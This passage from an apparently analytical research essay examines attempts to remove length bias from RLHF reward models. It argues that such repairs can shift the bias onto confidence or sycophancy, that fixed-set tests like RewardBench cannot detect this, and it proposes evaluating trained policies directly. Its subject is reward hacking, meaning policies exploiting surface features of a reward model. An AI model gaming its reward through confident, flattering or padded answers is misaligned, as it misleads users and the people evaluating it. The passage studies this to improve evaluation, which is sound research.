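The weight on confidence is 0.3 in every row. Before the repair removed it, the reward for length held confidence down by favouring long answers with caveats. The total amount of optimisation pressure is not fixed, although Lamparth and colleagues describe the effect as pressure moving from one feature to another. The policy in the second row moves less overall than the one in the first, as its lower KL divergence shows. If the developer then lowers β until the policy moves as far as before, as in the last row, confidence rises by 0.47.

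Whether removing length from the reward raises or lowers the policy's confidence depends on the covariance between length and confidence in the starting model's answers. If the covariance is +0.4, confidence would shift by 0.5 with length in the reward and by 0.3 without it, so removing length would make the policy less overconfident. If the covariance is zero, removing length would not affect confidence. Because the covariance depends on the starting model, the same repaired reward model can help one policy and harm another.

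The amplification view alone accounts for this shift. It is not the shift the extractability view predicts, because the reward model learns nothing new in the calculation. The GRPO experiment therefore shows that a bias can grow in the policy after a repair, but gives little evidence about which features a reward model would pick up next in preference training. The closest evidence is the slight rise in disagreement on structure and flattery after Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models, but that rise was too small to settle the question.

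### Why tests on a fixed set of answers miss the problem

Developers usually check a fix to a reward model by using the model to score a fixed set of answers, such as RewardBench, before and after the change. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can reliably distinguish a fix that removes the bias from one that moves it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

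Their proof constructs a case where the test results match but the outcomes differ. Each answer has three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. Users care only about quality, but the reward model adds up all three. The repair removes length, leaving confidence plus quality. The three features are uncorrelated in the test answers.

Four developers now train policies on the repaired reward model with β at 1. Their starting models differ only in how the length of their answers correlates with confidence and quality. The last three columns compare a policy trained on the repaired reward model with one trained on the original.

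| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Relocated bias |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Each change is minus the covariance, calculated as in the two-feature example. Every row uses the same reward model, repair and test answers, so any statistic computed from them is also the same, including accuracy and the correlations with length and true quality. The outcomes still range from a clear improvement to a clear loss.

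Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another surface feature as relocation, even a fall in confidence, which many developers would welcome. This doesn't weaken the proof, because changing the covariance in the third row to −0.5 makes confidence rise instead, and the test results still match.

The result shows that a fixed test can't guarantee the outcome, but not how often real starting models differ enough to matter. It also assumes that the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting model. A developer who tests on the starting model's own answers and knows β can estimate what the trained policy will do by weighting each answer by e^(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting model almost never writes, which is when over-optimisation does the most damage.

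Ranking tests also don't detect changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but affects the policy exactly as halving β does. A repair usually changes the spread of the scores, so the policy can shift even when the repaired model ranks every pair of answers as before.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring the trained policies' own answers is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is nearly true by definition, because they define the outcomes by how quality and other features change in those answers. The result is useful in practice because it shows which measurements developers need to report.

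### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a method that Zeyu Huang and colleagues published in 2025, which estimates how reward varies with length near each answer and subtracts the estimate from the score. Across five reward models on AlpacaEval's prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Because this figure pools answers to different prompts, it doesn't show how much length bias remains among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones a policy chooses between.

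After the correction, the four newer reward models all had a negative correlation between length and reward within prompts, and for three of them it was further from zero than before. On school maths problems, all five models had a positive correlation. A correction based on answers pooled across prompts partly removes differences between prompts, so it can overshoot within each one.

When the corrected reward models picked the best of several answers, the length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on maths problems fell by 3.6 points in one case. Lamparth and colleagues judge that two of their re-tests were clear failures that would have counted as successes under the pooled correlation. They also re-tested Fein and colleagues' method of projecting out a direction, which kept its benefit for four of the five reward models. Fein is also an author of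 the critique.

They then surveyed 30 published repairs. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, including length-regularised DPO, balancing the data for length, and the two methods they had re-tested. The papers on another 12 found that the answers of a trained or optimised policy improved, but did not report enough about other surface features to rule out that the bias had moved to one of them. The papers on the remaining 13 did not measure whether the policy's answers had improved. None of the papers reported the evidence needed to tell whether a repair had removed the bias or only moved it, and none measured the policy's confidence after the repair.

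The survey shows that evidence is missing, not that most repairs fail. Deciding what counts as "true quality" in each paper also takes some interpretation, since most papers report a win rate from a language-model judge or accuracy on a benchmark.

### Length can remain in the network

Correcting a reward model for length can change its score without removing length information from its hidden states. Michael Mendelson and Yonatan Belinkov studied a similar problem in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, using BERT models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tend to answer yes when the second sentence repeats words from the first. The methods they tested use a weak model to capture this shortcut, then train the main model mostly on examples the weak model gets wrong.

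One study measured how easily a probe could tell whether the second sentence repeated a stretch of the first. The score is the number of bits needed to encode the answers without the probe divided by the number needed with it, so a higher score means this shortcut is easier to extract. On one large dataset, the score was 1.9 for the pretrained network, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 3.9 and 4.7 after repairs meant to reduce reliance on the shortcut. The repair with the highest score changed behaviour the most, raising accuracy on trick examples from 6.5% to 57.6%. Making one of the repairs stronger raised the score further. On another dataset, a few repairs improved behaviour without making the shortcut easier to extract.

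If reward models behave the same way, removing length bias from one would make length easier to extract from its network. On the extractability view, the bias could then return quickly if a developer later fine-tuned the model on ordinary preference pairs. This is an extrapolation, because Mendelson and Belinkov didn't test reward models or later rounds of training.

In the study's control measurements, sentence length was the only one of nine linguistic properties that a probe could read more easily from a randomly initialised BERT network (a score of 3.0) than from the pretrained one (2.2). BERT therefore represents length before any training, whereas properties such as verb tense become readable only through pretraining. This supports the claim that length is easy to extract, but the study did not measure answer quality.

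### The repairers' reply and a better test

Developers of these repairs can reply that their policies write better answers, whatever happens to other features. Zhao and colleagues make a version of this argument. They say the repaired model's lower accuracy on pairs won by the longer answer does not mean it lost ability, since a model that always picked the longer answer would get all those pairs right. They add that the trained policies improved on several independent tests. The Qwen policy's average score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 4.44 to 4.82, and its accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 17.4% to 19.0%.

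This is evidence against the claim that removing length always does harm, but the bias could still have moved to another feature. In the second row of the table of outcomes, quality improves while another feature shifts, and further training could exploit that feature. The win rates also come from GPT-4, and language-model judges tend to mark down answers that express doubt, so a policy could win more often by becoming more confident.

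Another possible reply is to remove several biases at once, which Wang and colleagues' penalty could in principle do. Lamparth and colleagues accept that this may help, provided developers then check the trained policy. Even if that check found no bias, it would cover only the features the developers had listed.

One proposal is that anyone who claims to have repaired a reward model should test both the repaired and unrepaired versions, using best-of-N or a short PPO or GRPO run from the same fixed starting policy. They would compare the answers and report the change in true quality, the change in the spread of the scores, and changes in at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They would repeat the test on at least two starting policies from different model families, because the outcome depends on the starting policy. A change would count only if it exceeded what chance could produce.

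When removing the length effect makes answers worse, developers can investigate why by subtracting only part of it, such as a quarter or half of the estimated effect. If some partial correction improves the answers, the full correction was too strong. If every partial correction makes them worse, the longer answers probably contained information that readers need. The GRPO experiment would be well suited to this check, with values of λ well below 4.

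The test's weak point is that it relies on a measure of true quality. TriviaQA provides one for factual accuracy, but no equivalent exists for advice or explanation, where length bias matters most. Lamparth and colleagues also compare only averages, so they would miss a policy that became overconfident on some questions and too cautious on others.

The test also would not show whether preference training shifts to another easy feature when length is removed. To find out, researchers could train two reward models on the same preference pairs, one of them with length removed, and score answers rewritten to change only their confidence, use of lists or flattery. If surface features compete, the model without length should reward these features more than the ordinary model does. If length was only masking the model's concept of quality, the gap between its scores for correct and incorrect answers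 should widen instead.
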